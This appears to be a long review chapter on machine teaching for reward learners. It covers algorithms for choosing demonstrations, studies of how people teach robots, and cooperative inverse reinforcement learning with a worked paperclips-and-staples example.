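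The teaching algorithm failed when the learner could not represent the reward. In another version of the driving task, driving in the reserved lane was good unless police were present, and a learner that represented reward as a simple weighted sum could not express that exception. The algorithm kept choosing demonstrations on the road with the police because the learner's performance there never improved. Across all the roads, the learner performed worse than it did with random demonstrations.

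Zayanov and colleagues' teacher observes one drive per round instead of five from every starting point, which would be demanding, particularly for a human learner. The teacher chooses where the learner should start, uses IRL to infer the learner's current policy from the drive, and then picks a demonstration that is likely under the right policy but unlikely under the learner's.

The teacher is now doing IRL on the learner, but IRL assumes that the demonstrator's policy never changes, and a learner's policy changes after every lesson. Zayanov and colleagues therefore gave older drives less weight when choosing where the learner should start, and updated the estimate of its policy from the latest drive alone. With these changes, the learner needed 46 rounds on average to bring its loss down to 0.5. It needed 27 with a teacher that always knew its policy, 96 with random demonstrations, and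 102 with a teacher that used the unmodified methods, which ignore changes in the learner's policy. The 46 rounds are also encouraging because the simulated learner chose its actions by a different rule from the one the teacher assumed.

### One demonstration for several learners

Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, studied teaching several learners at once and proved that two learners can acquire the same reward from one shared set of demonstrations only if the same policy is optimal for both. For example, if a move always works for one learner but usually fails for another, they may need different actions to reach the same goal. Showing either action then misleads one learner, and showing neither leaves both unsure. More examples don't help, although they do in simpler problems where learners differ only in their prior beliefs.

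Their algorithm works out the best policy for each learner, shows the whole class the demonstrations that suit everyone and gives the rest individually. In a simulated toothbrushing task, one of two learners could not hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. When lessons were planned for only one of them, the pair lost an average of 4% or 50% of the achievable reward, depending on which learner the lessons were for. With the algorithm, they lost none and needed 11% less demonstration than in two separate courses. In a task about adding numbers, where one learner had to write down the carried digit and the other could remember it, sharing demonstrations did not reduce the amount needed. These results assume that the teacher knows exactly what each learner can do.

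### When the learner sees different features

A learner may be unable to observe everything its teacher cares about, as when a car's sensors don't register something that matters to a human driver. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, show that an optimal demonstration can then be the wrong one to give. In one example, five squares in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is on the middle square. The optimal policy goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two squares, averaging 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that tries to match how often the teacher visits the middle square may go to the left-hand end and average −0.75.

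If the teacher moves back and forth between the middle square and the one to its right, the learner gets 0.25, or −0.25 if it is on the wrong side. This demonstration is better only for a teacher who wants to limit the worst outcome. If the learner is equally likely to go either way, both demonstrations average zero.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the teaching risk, ρ. When the learner sees some features and misses others, and the true weight vector has length 1, ρ is the length of the part that belongs to the missing features. With a weight of 0.8 on a visible feature and 0.6 on a hidden one, ρ is 0.6. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly on the features it sees, the difference in their returns is at most

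ρ × ‖μ(teacher) − μ(learner)‖

In the row of five squares, ρ is 1 because the only square the learner recognises has a weight of zero. Adding a sensor can reduce ρ, but giving more demonstrations cannot. Haug and colleagues' algorithm adds whichever available feature reduces ρ the most. On simulated grids, it did much better than adding features at random, and almost as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's training with each feature. Learners often did well even when ρ was high, so the bound is pessimistic. The teacher can compute ρ only if it knows what the learner cannot observe.

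### Letting the teacher see what the robot expects

A robot can help its teacher choose demonstrations by revealing what it has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a robot that learns to sort objects into bins. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin it expects the teacher to choose, and moves faster the more confident it is. Without this feedback, simulated teachers with a wrong model of the robot greatly overestimated how much it had learned. The feedback largely corrected their estimates, but it improved the robot's learning only when the teacher was wrong about the robot's prior belief. If the robot lacked a feature it needed, no choice of demonstrations could teach it the task.

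Huang and colleagues found much the same with 87 people online who taught a robot to sort objects into bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, and objects farther out belonged in the bin of the same shape. When the robot started out strongly biased toward putting everything in the closest bin, feedback led people to show more of the outer objects, and the robot sorted better. When the robot could not detect shape, feedback gave people a more accurate idea of its abilities, but they also showed it more demonstrations and it sorted worse. They kept trying to teach the shape rule, much as the simulated driving teacher kept returning to the road with the police. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement, but it would not explain why only one kind of robot benefited.

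In a further study, 17 students taught a real robot that gave feedback by turning its head towards the expected bin. Nobody told them what the gaze meant. Nine realised that it showed what the robot believed, and their robots learned better with the feedback than without it. The other eight thought the robot was watching the object or nodding, and their teaching did not improve.

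## How people teach robots, and how they can be helped to, from 2008

People have to guess what a learner will conclude from each demonstration, whereas a teaching algorithm can calculate it. People also try to tell robots things that their learning algorithms cannot interpret. In *Teachable robots* (2008), Thomaz and Breazeal reported that people who trained a robot with rewards and punishments used them to guide its next action as well as to evaluate its last one.

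### Rewards used as advice

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes the experiment behind this finding. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. They could only send rewards between −1 and 1, and click on an object to make a reward about it. The instructions described the rewards as feedback. Even so, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which only makes sense as a hint to use it next. For eight participants, fewer than half of their rewards about objects were about the one Sophie had used last.

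Sophie had no way to take the hint. It learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it updates the estimate for the action just taken:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward and η is the learning rate, which was 0.3 for Sophie. Suppose Sophie has just put down the eggs, all the estimates are still 0, and a participant sends a reward of 1 to suggest picking up the bowl next. The estimate for putting down the eggs rises to 0.3 and the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at 0, so the participant's suggestion reinforces the action Sophie has just taken instead of the one the participant wanted.

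On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. They may have wanted to encourage the robot, or given up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it. Either way, the rewards did not measure how well Sophie was doing.

The rewards people gave also depended on what they thought of the robot. People gave more feedback as they realised that it was working, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to give less as they got used to the task, and Q-learning benefits more from early rewards. Many tried rewarding particular objects, but stopped once they worked out that this made no difference, because the software applied every reward to the whole situation.

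Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot to suit its teachers. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of their 2008 paper, Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task when people had a separate way to send guidance. In another version, Sophie looked at objects for longer when it was less certain what to do, and people gave more guidance at those moments and less at others. A version that could undo its last action after a punishment learned faster, and its teachers no longer felt that it was ignoring them.

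### Showing a task instead of doing it

People also change their demonstrations when they want someone to learn from them. In 2016, Ho and colleagues proposed a model of this. Suppose a teacher wants to explain even numbers with three examples. If repeats are allowed, random draws from a list of even numbers are as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But the second set is a much better lesson, because the first also fits the idea that "even number" means the number 2.

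The model, which also described the teacher in the grass-and-pavement example, applies this idea to reward functions. If b(r | D) is a literal observer's belief in r after watching demonstration D, starting from equal belief in every candidate, a person who is showing the task chooses D with probability

P(D | r) = b(r | D)^α / Σ b(r | D′)^α

where the sum runs over all the demonstrations they could give. At α = 0 they choose at random.

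A small grid can illustrate how this separates showing from doing. A person starts in the middle of the bottom row, with a possible goal in each top corner. They can reach the left-hand goal in two steps by going left then up, or up then left. Someone just doing the task might take each route 47.5% of the time. Someone heading for the right-hand goal would sometimes reach the left one by mistake, perhaps 4% of the time by going up first and 1% by going left first, which is rarer because the first step is already a mistake. A literal observer's belief in the left-hand goal is therefore 0.98 after seeing the person go left then up, and 0.92 after seeing them go up then left.

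At α = 1, the person showing the task barely prefers either direction, going left first 49% of the time and up first 46%, but at α = 20 they go left first 77% of the time. Ho and colleagues proved that this kind of preference arises even though every path ends at a goal.

They tested the model in two online experiments. In the first, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Those in the "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Those in the "showing" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner who did not know the goal did after seeing their moves. One goal lay up and to the right of the start, and going up first was clearer because going right first also led towards another goal. Across the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people took the clearer path on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials when showing and 1.05 when doing.

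The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people who were showing changed direction more than once on 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for those who were doing. Ho and colleagues suggest that the swerve was meant to signal a direct approach to the goal. They noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so this explanation needs a separate test.

The second experiment, with 58 people, used the grid of coloured tiles. Dangerous colours lost people 2 points, and white tiles were always safe. People showing the task walked over more kinds of safe tile and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones. They also went back and forth between safe tiles of different colours. They revisited 1.38 states on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. The two groups won about the same number of points.

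The teachers could take these detours because extra steps carried no penalty. The model predicts loops only when the penalty for a longer path is small, so people teaching a robot to carry heavy boxes would probably make fewer loops.

The model of showing matched the showing group's paths better than ordinary planning did, while ordinary planning better matched the doing group's. The first result alone is weak evidence, because the model of showing has four adjustable parameters and ordinary planning has one, but this extra flexibility does not explain the second result. In the showing group, the best-fitting α was 1 for five of the eight reward functions and between 5 and 20 for the other three. People were therefore often far from the ideal teacher who always picks the clearest path, and a robot that expects such a teacher will infer too much from what they do.

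Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the human is literal. It learned weights closer to the true ones from showing than from doing, whether the paths came from people or from the models. A literal robot can therefore benefit from a pedagogic human even if it does not model the human as a teacher. Later researchers reused the data to test robots with different models of the human.

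The result may depend on a restriction that prevented the algorithm from giving coloured tiles positive weights. Someone who walks back and forth between orange and purple tiles is showing that both are safe. Under the restriction, the highest weight the algorithm could give them was zero, which was correct. Without it, a literal robot might have inferred that the person enjoyed walking on them.

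### What people assume about the learner

To teach well, a person also needs to know roughly how the robot learns. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had people train different learners, and took the learners people trained best as a sign of how they expected a learner to behave. Participants saw a dog on a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end. They rewarded or punished each step, and had 40 steps to teach it to head home from every tile. The dog started on the tile next to its home and was returned to that tile each time it got home. A good teacher therefore had to drive it away from home first and then teach it to come back.

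All the dogs used versions of Q-learning. Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher could train any of them equally fast, in 11 steps on average. However, among the dogs that changed their estimates quickly, people succeeded with about half of those that ignored future reward (γ = 0) but less than a quarter of those that gave it a weight of 0.9.

Foresight causes trouble because people often use reward to mean "correct" or "incorrect", while the learner tries to collect as much of it as possible. Suppose a teacher gives a dog 1 for every step towards home and −0.5 for every step away, and training ends when it gets home. With γ = 0.9, a dog one step from home gets 1 by going in, but a discounted total of about 2.1 if it keeps stepping back and then forward. A dog with γ = 0 repeats whatever earned praise and goes home. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's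 rewards taught learners loops of this kind.

Two other kinds of dog also ignored future rewards, but people succeeded with only 26% to 33% of them. These dogs added up or averaged all the rewards they had ever received for an action, so they were slow to unlearn. That matters in this task because the teacher first has to reward the wrong direction. People did best with a dog that responded immediately to the latest reward.

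The screen always showed the dog's current estimates. Letting people preview how a reward would change those estimates did not significantly change the success rate and only slightly reduced the number of steps. Even with the easiest dog, people needed 21 or 22 steps when they succeeded, while the ideal teacher averaged 11. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers discarded people's successes as luck if they took fewer than 11 steps, even though 11 was only the ideal teacher's average.

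Experiments like these show how people teach with the tools they are given. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) argue that such experiments hide how people would prefer to teach, because participants are already adjusting to the robot's limitations. The researchers showed 34 people six videos of two robots learning, one cleaning a floor and the other pushing a box of medicine across a table. The videos covered early, middle and late training, and after each one participants wrote how they would help the robot learn better.

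Hilpert and colleagues used the 204 answers to build a framework called TOSS (triggers, objectives, signals and strategies). A trigger is robot behaviour that makes the teacher want to step in, such as continual aimless wandering. The objective is what the teacher wants to change, the signal is how they convey it, and the strategy is their overall approach. In one answer, the trigger was that the arm sometimes moved dramatically sideways, the objective was precision, and the signal was advice to make shorter movements. Teachers could skip parts of this sequence, for example by giving advice before anything had gone wrong.

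Some participants acted as coaches and responded to what the robot did. Others wanted to act as engineers, giving the robot a sensor or a better gripper, or as designers, making the task easier by removing some of the vases. Most interfaces for robot teaching accept only the coach's signals. Many participants also wanted to tell the robot facts, such as where the vases were or what the goal was. They assumed that a robot could understand and use such statements, but neither of these robots could.

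Some respondents described deliberately doing nothing. The reason might be that the robot had mastered the task, that it should work things out for itself, or that the teacher had run out of ideas. A robot that interprets inaction as approval would be right only in the first case.

Unlike in the experiments with Sophie and the dogs, participants in this study did not teach anything, so their answers show what they think they would do. The sample was small and three quarters male, and one researcher did most of the coding. The framework is a useful list of what a model of teaching should cover, but it does not predict how often people will do each thing.

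People can be wrong even about whether a robot is learning. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of human-robot teaching. In three of them, the robots followed scripts or repeated fixed movements, and nothing the person did changed the robots' later behaviour. The robots' gaze and responsiveness still convinced people that they were learning, and people exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing for the robots' benefit. How a robot appears can therefore change how people teach it, and anyone who infers a reward from such demonstrations has to allow for the exaggeration. The 20 studies came from the reference list of a single earlier paper, so they do not show how common this effect is.

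### Training the teacher

As well as designing robots for untrained people, researchers can train people to give demonstrations that suit the robot. In simulations by Sun and colleagues at King's College London, policies cloned from small data sets did much better when the demonstrations were consistent. The team also tested whether novices could learn to give consistent demonstrations and keep the skill.

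Twenty people with no knowledge of robotics took part, ten in each of two groups. They wore a headset and moved real objects by hand while keeping their fingertips aligned with a virtual gripper. Each phase of the study consisted of 30 demonstrations:

1. Everyone demonstrated how to grasp and lift a prism, and then a cube.
2. Everyone practised with the prism for three phases. One group saw guidance in the headset. A tube showed where to move, coloured surfaces showed where to grip, and a bar showed whether they were moving too fast. The other group practised without guidance.
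3. Everyone demonstrated with the prism and the cube again, without guidance, and then placed two objects in a bowl in a set order.

For each participant and tested task, Sun and colleagues trained a new policy on that person's demonstrations and ran it ten times on a real robot arm. About two months later, the same people came back and taught new tasks without guidance or a refresher. The table gives the policies' average success rates.

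| Task | Guided group | Unguided group |
|---|---|---|
| Prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Two objects in order, after practice | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching round an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

After practice, the guided group led by an average of 63 percentage points on the prism and cube and by 55 points on the longer task. Two months later, it led by 24 points on the obstacle task and 39 points on the fruit.

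Ninety practice demonstrations without guidance made almost no difference. This makes sense, because every demonstration in the data sets completed the task, and a person watching their own successful grasps cannot tell that a robot will learn badly from them. The guided group became more consistent in how they angled the gripper as it closed on the prism. The average difference in angle between two of a person's demonstrations fell from about 19 degrees before practice to about 4 degrees afterwards.

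The obstacle task tested whether people had learned only to repeat one movement. Participants gave 30 demonstrations of passing the obstacle on the left and 30 on the right. Policies trained on both groups' demonstrations used both routes, and those from the guided group succeeded more often on each. People can therefore teach this learner well using more than one solution, as long as they demonstrate each one consistently.

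A separate group of ten novices had the same amount of practice and then received general warnings, such as about speed and collisions, while recording. Their policies succeeded 20% of the time with the prism, 27% with the cube and never with two objects. People who trained beforehand and recorded without help did far better. But the warnings did not cover the same things as the training, so the comparison does not show whether it is better to help people before or during recording.

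The differences are large enough that ten people per group can show that the training worked here, but that is too few to show how much its effect would vary between people. The study also used only one learning algorithm, one kind of robot arm and objects that stayed still on a table. Experts chose the path, the grip and the speed limit for this robot, so someone would have to choose them again for a very different task or learner.

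Teachers of a different learner might need the opposite training. Cakmak and Lopes advised teachers of an IRL learner to look for situations where several routes are nearly equally good, and 30 nearly identical demonstrations would contain few of those. Trained demonstrations could also mislead a robot that infers rewards. The guided participants stayed below a speed limit because they had been trained to, but a literal IRL robot might infer that they disliked speed.

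### Robots that guide their teachers

The demonstrations a robot requests can also influence how people teach. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that follows a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. The robot starts with one complete demonstration and practises from a point near the end, only a few steps from the goal. As it improves, it moves the starting point back. It prefers starting points from which it succeeds sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. At intervals it asks the person for a new demonstration, each time starting farther from the goal.

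Twenty-six people used a joystick to teach a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle. They first chose ten starting positions themselves. Half of them then gave ten demonstrations that the curriculum robot requested, while the other half taught a robot that requested demonstrations in situations where its estimates were least reliable. Finally, everyone chose starting positions again, first for the same task and then for one with a second obstacle.

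While the robots were choosing, the median time to teach the curriculum robot was about 40% of that for the other robot, and people made 5 failed attempts instead of 11. Part of the time saved must come from shorter demonstrations, since many began close to the goal. The two groups rated the work equally demanding, perhaps because both struggled with the joystick.

People also learned from the robots' requests. Eight of the 13 who taught the curriculum robot noticed that it was moving from easy situations to harder ones, and seven said they later did the same when they chose the situations themselves. Only one of the 13 in the other group worked out what their robot was doing. Five people in that group still changed their approach, often without understanding why the robot needed help where it did.

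After guidance, the median success rate was 90% in the curriculum group and 0% in the other. On the new task it was 45% and 0%. These differences partly reflect the robots, because each group taught the kind of robot that had guided it, and the curriculum robot was the better learner. In simulations where both robots learned from the same expert's demonstrations, the curriculum robot reached a 100% success rate on the first of these tasks and the other about 40%. Comparing each group with its own earlier teaching is fairer, and the median improvement was 15 percentage points with the curriculum and zero without it. Practice could explain some of this gain, and the other robot may have learned too poorly for better teaching to show in its results. A test in which both groups taught the same robot would show whether the curriculum improved their teaching.

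### Robots that state what they have understood

A robot can tell its teacher directly what it has learned. This is most useful when the teacher's knowledge of what the robot has learned is out of date. For example, one family member might teach a household robot where the mug goes, and another, unaware of this, might teach it again. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, conference paper, May 2027) calls the gap between what the robot has learned and what the teacher thinks it has learned "teacher-model drift".

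They measure it in bits. Suppose the mug and the fork each have four possible places on the table, so the robot begins with 16 equally likely combinations. Once somebody has taught it where the mug goes, four remain. A person who missed that lesson still thinks there are 16, so the drift is log₂(16/4) = 2 bits. If they teach the mug's place again, they expect to convey 2 bits of information and actually convey none. If they happen to teach the fork's place, they convey the full 2 bits. Mirenzi and Admoni proved that, when teaching is free of errors,

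information conveyed ≥ information expected − drift

so drift limits how much of a lesson can go to waste.

The robot reduces the drift with an understanding statement, an idea Mirenzi and Admoni take from earlier work by Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni. The robot shows two arrangements of the table and marks the one it believes is better. The simplest statement summarises the robot's current belief. Alternatively, the robot can track what the teacher probably thinks the robot knows, then pick a statement that is consistent with its own belief and corrects as much of the teacher's picture as possible. Mirenzi and Admoni call this a ToM-2 statement, after second-order theory of mind, which means reasoning about what someone else thinks you believe.

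In simulations, four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons. To reach a set level of accuracy with 20 features, the robot needed about 22 rounds without statements and 19 with ToM-2 statements; summaries did not help with that many features. It needed 16 rounds when every teacher always knew exactly what it had learned, and 32 when it chose its own comparison questions. The robot therefore learned in fewer rounds from even poorly informed teachers than by asking its own questions, but these teachers were simulated and chose each lesson by calculation.

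The study with real people found much smaller benefits. Each of 101 participants taught a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot's final belief was closer to the true reward with ToM-2 statements than with summaries or no statements. The average advantage over no statements was 0.30 times its standard deviation across participants. If the advantage follows a bell curve, about 62% of people did better with the statements and the rest did worse.

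The final belief also depends on the simulated teacher's lessons, so Mirenzi and Admoni separately measured how much the participants' own lessons reduced the robot's regret. These lessons still reduced regret more with ToM-2 statements than with no statements, but the advantage over summaries was small enough to be due to chance. They did not analyse the blocks in which the robot chose the questions, so it remains open whether real people, with or without statements, teach the robot better through their own lessons than by answering its questions.

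The robot chooses its statements by assuming that people update their picture of it as it would, and that they take in everything it states. Participants had to put each statement into their own words, but they could answer "not sure". If someone misunderstood a statement about the mug, the robot would still treat that part of their picture as corrected and move on. That person might then teach the mug's place a second time.

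## Reward learning as a cooperative game, 2016

Optimal teaching is the problem of finding the best lesson for a given learner, and IRL is the problem of finding the reward behind a person's given behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined the two in a game they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The human and the robot share one reward, which only the human knows, and each can take account of how the other will respond.

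"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" starts from two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and then pursue it. First, a robot that learned from someone's mornings that coffee is good would try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by having the robot maximize the person's reward instead. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is doing the task efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long.

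### The elements of the game

A CIRL game is a Markov decision process with a second player and a hidden reward. It has eight elements:

- S is the set of states of the world.
- Aᴴ is the set of actions the human can take.
- Aᴿ is the set of actions the robot can take, which may be different.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the human takes action aᴴ and the robot takes action aᴿ.
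- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each parameter θ, such as a list of weights, picks out one candidate reward function.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward that both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter.
- γ is the discount factor.

The starting state and θ are drawn from a distribution P₀, which both players know. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. At each step, both players see the state, act, and then see each other's action. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected discounted return over all the values θ might take.

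The reward depends on who does what, so it can treat the two players differently. This matters for the walker who is allowed on the grass but wants to keep the robot off it. The walker misled the robot because the robot considered only two possibilities, that grass was allowed or that it was forbidden. In a CIRL game, Θ can include a third, that people may walk on the grass and robots may not. If the walker keeps to the pavement to show this, the robot may never find out whether people can use the grass, but it will correctly stay off.

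### Why teaching and learning pay

The definition contains no reward for teaching or learning. The human teaches because part of their return comes from what the robot does later, and a robot that knows more about θ does better. The robot learns because its return is the human's return, which it can't increase much without finding out what the human wants.

A human in a CIRL game therefore has no reason to remove uncertainty that would not change the robot's behaviour, whereas Cakmak and Lopes' algorithm picks demonstrations to reduce the learner's uncertainty, whatever it is about. The game also counts the bother of answering a question as part of the human's reward, so the robot should ask only if it expects the improvement in its behaviour to outweigh that bother. In DemPref, a designer had to express a person's time in bits of information to make this comparison.

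Earlier models of assistance lacked this incentive. Fern and colleagues' 2014 model, for example, has a robot help a person whose goal is hidden, but treats the person as part of the environment, with fixed habits. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but employees have goals of their own. In a CIRL game, the only obstacle is that the robot lacks information.

### One planner in place of two players

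Finding the best pair of policies is easier in a CIRL game than in the general two-player problem, because the players see all the same things except for θ. In the general problem, each player may have seen things that the other has not, so each has to consider what the other might have seen and what the other thinks they have seen. That problem is NEXP-complete, and known methods take time that grows doubly exponentially.

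Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, which lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator sees this action and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with one decision maker. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so it has |S| × |Θ| states. Any pair of policies in the game has an equivalent plan for the coordinator.

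In the example of grass and pavement, θ is either "allowed" or "forbidden" and the human has two actions, so there are four decision rules. The human can always take the grass, always take the pavement, take the grass only if it is allowed, or take the grass only if it is forbidden. The pedagogic human uses the third rule, and a robot that knows the human is using it will reason as the pragmatic robot did.

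A decision maker in a POMDP needs to remember only its belief, and the robot has the same belief as the coordinator because it sees everything the coordinator sees. There is therefore a best pair of policies in which the robot needs only the current state and its belief, and the human needs only these and θ. The human can work out the robot's belief because both have watched the same events and started from the same P₀. If the human doesn't follow their policy from this pair, and instead loses patience after a third mistake, for example, the robot may have to remember more.

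One of the paper's reviewers thought the proof was wrong or unclear, because it had the robot simulate a coordinator who also directs the human. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) adds the missing step, explaining that each player can run a private copy of the coordinator and carry out only their own part of its plan.

The reduced problem can still be very large, because the number of decision rules is the number of human actions raised to the power of the number of possible rewards. With four actions and ten possible rewards, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) rules at every step. Later methods avoid listing all the rules. The game in *AssistanceZero* (2025), for example, has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards.

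### Apprenticeship as a special case

In the apprenticeship version of the game, the human and robot take turns during a learning phase, and the robot then acts alone in a deployment phase. Because the robot gets no more information about θ once deployment starts, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could apply Ramachandran and Amir's result that the robot should plan for the average reward under its belief. If the reward is linear in θ, the robot can act as if θ were equal to its average under that belief.

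IRL assumes that the human takes whichever action earns them the most reward on their own turn, ignoring its effect on the robot. If the human does this, the robot's best response is to infer θ from their actions by IRL and then plan for the average θ under its estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an example in which a human facing an IRL robot would do better by acting differently.

### Paperclips and staples

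A human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes either two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees this and makes either 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

The expert, who ignores the robot, earns 2(1 − θ) from two staples, 1 from one of each and 2θ from two paperclips, so they make two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. If θ is 0.5, all three choices earn 1, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the expert makes one of each.

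A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, which makes 90 staples worth 67.5 and 50 of each worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, since 90 of either would be worth only 45.

The human's choice therefore determines both players' output:

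| The human makes | The robot makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 0.98 + 44.1 = 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, the expert makes two staples. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, one of each is at least as good as two staples when

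51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92

and at least as good as two paperclips when

51 ≥ 92θ, or θ ≤ 51/92.

The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554). If only the robot's output mattered, the limits would be 4/9 and 5/9, a slightly wider interval. The difference comes from the reward the human gives up on their own turn by making one of each.

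The robot has no reason to change its policy in response. If it knows that the human is teaching, it takes one of each to mean that θ lies somewhere in the interval, and its average estimate is still 0.5. If the human makes two staples, the robot's average estimate now falls to about 0.22, and it still makes 90 staples. Each policy is a best response to the other. The literal robot is wrongly certain that θ is 0.5 when it may be 0.49, but it still chooses the right action.

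The example proves that an expert demonstration may not be the best response to an IRL robot, but the average gain from teaching is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the two players earn 69.0 with the expert and 69.3 with the teacher, whose policies differ for only 11% of values. Knowing θ exactly would increase the value of the robot's own output by an average of just 0.28 after an expert demonstration and about 0.0001 after the teacher's. After the teacher's demonstration, the robot should therefore not ask any question that takes noticeable effort to answer.

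One of the four reviewers who assessed the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the NIPS conference in 2016 wondered whether the result arises only because the human and the robot have different actions. In this example, the result depends on the robot making ten fewer items when it specialises. If it could make 100 staples or 100 paperclips, 50 of each would never be the better choice, and the expert would have nothing more to teach it. A navigation experiment in the same paper shows that different actions aren't necessary in general. In that experiment, the human steers the same robot with the same moves, and instructive demonstrations still help.

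Another reviewer doubted that people's rewards depend so closely in practice on how well a robot learns. In this example, even a very weak dependence can be enough to make teaching worthwhile. At θ = 0.49, the human should make one of each even if they value the robot's output only 0.5% as much as their own. A visitor who will never benefit from the robot would still have no reason to teach it.

### Instructive demonstrations

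In larger tasks, nobody can check every possible demonstration by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore devised a shortcut for rewards that are weighted sums of features and a robot that matches feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng's does. The human picks the path τ that maximises

θ·f(τ) − η‖f_θ − f(τ)‖²

where f(τ) is the path's feature total and f_θ is the average total that the robot would expect from someone whose weights are θ. The first term is the reward for the path itself. The second is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading total, and η sets how much that matters.

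Suppose a person has ten steps, each worth 1 at place A and 0.9 at place B. An expert who starts at A stays there and earns 10. The robot sees ten steps at A and none at B, so it gets little evidence that B is valuable. The person could instead spend five steps at A, one moving between the two and four at B, and earn 8.6. If the robot expects someone with these preferences to average five steps at A and four at B, the second path has no penalty, while the first has a penalty of (5² + 4²)η, or 41η. The person should therefore visit both places if η is above about 0.034. The robot can then choose well if it later starts next to B.

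The experiment tested this on a grid. During the first half of the run, a simulated human steered the robot from the middle of the map, and in the second half the robot started from a random place and acted alone. Each feature measured closeness to a fixed point. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers sampled 500 reward functions for each of two versions, one with 3 features and one with 10, and compared expert and instructive demonstrations for every one. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages:

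| | Expert demonstration | Instructive demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, 3 features | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Distance from the true reward, 3 features | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Regret, 10 features | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Distance from the true reward, 10 features | 15.3 | 13.3 |

With three features, the robot learned the reward almost perfectly. With ten, the learned reward was nearly as far from the true one as before. Regret still fell by almost three quarters because the demonstration had conveyed the parts of the reward that affected the robot's behavior.

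The researchers also varied the β that the robot assumes for the human, and regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any demonstration. If it expects perfection, it predicts the same best path for many different rewards, so the human cannot show it which reward is right. If it expects moderate noise, small differences in reward lead to small differences in the totals it expects, and the human can aim for the right totals.

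The experiment had no human participants, which one reviewer saw as a serious gap. The simulated human knew the robot's learning algorithm and calculated each path, advantages that the people in Cakmak and Lopes' study lacked. Another reviewer asked whether the expert did badly only because it gave a single demonstration. Having only one demonstration probably explains part of the result. The rule works by making one path resemble the average of many, and several expert demonstrations from different starting points would also have shown the robot more than one good place.

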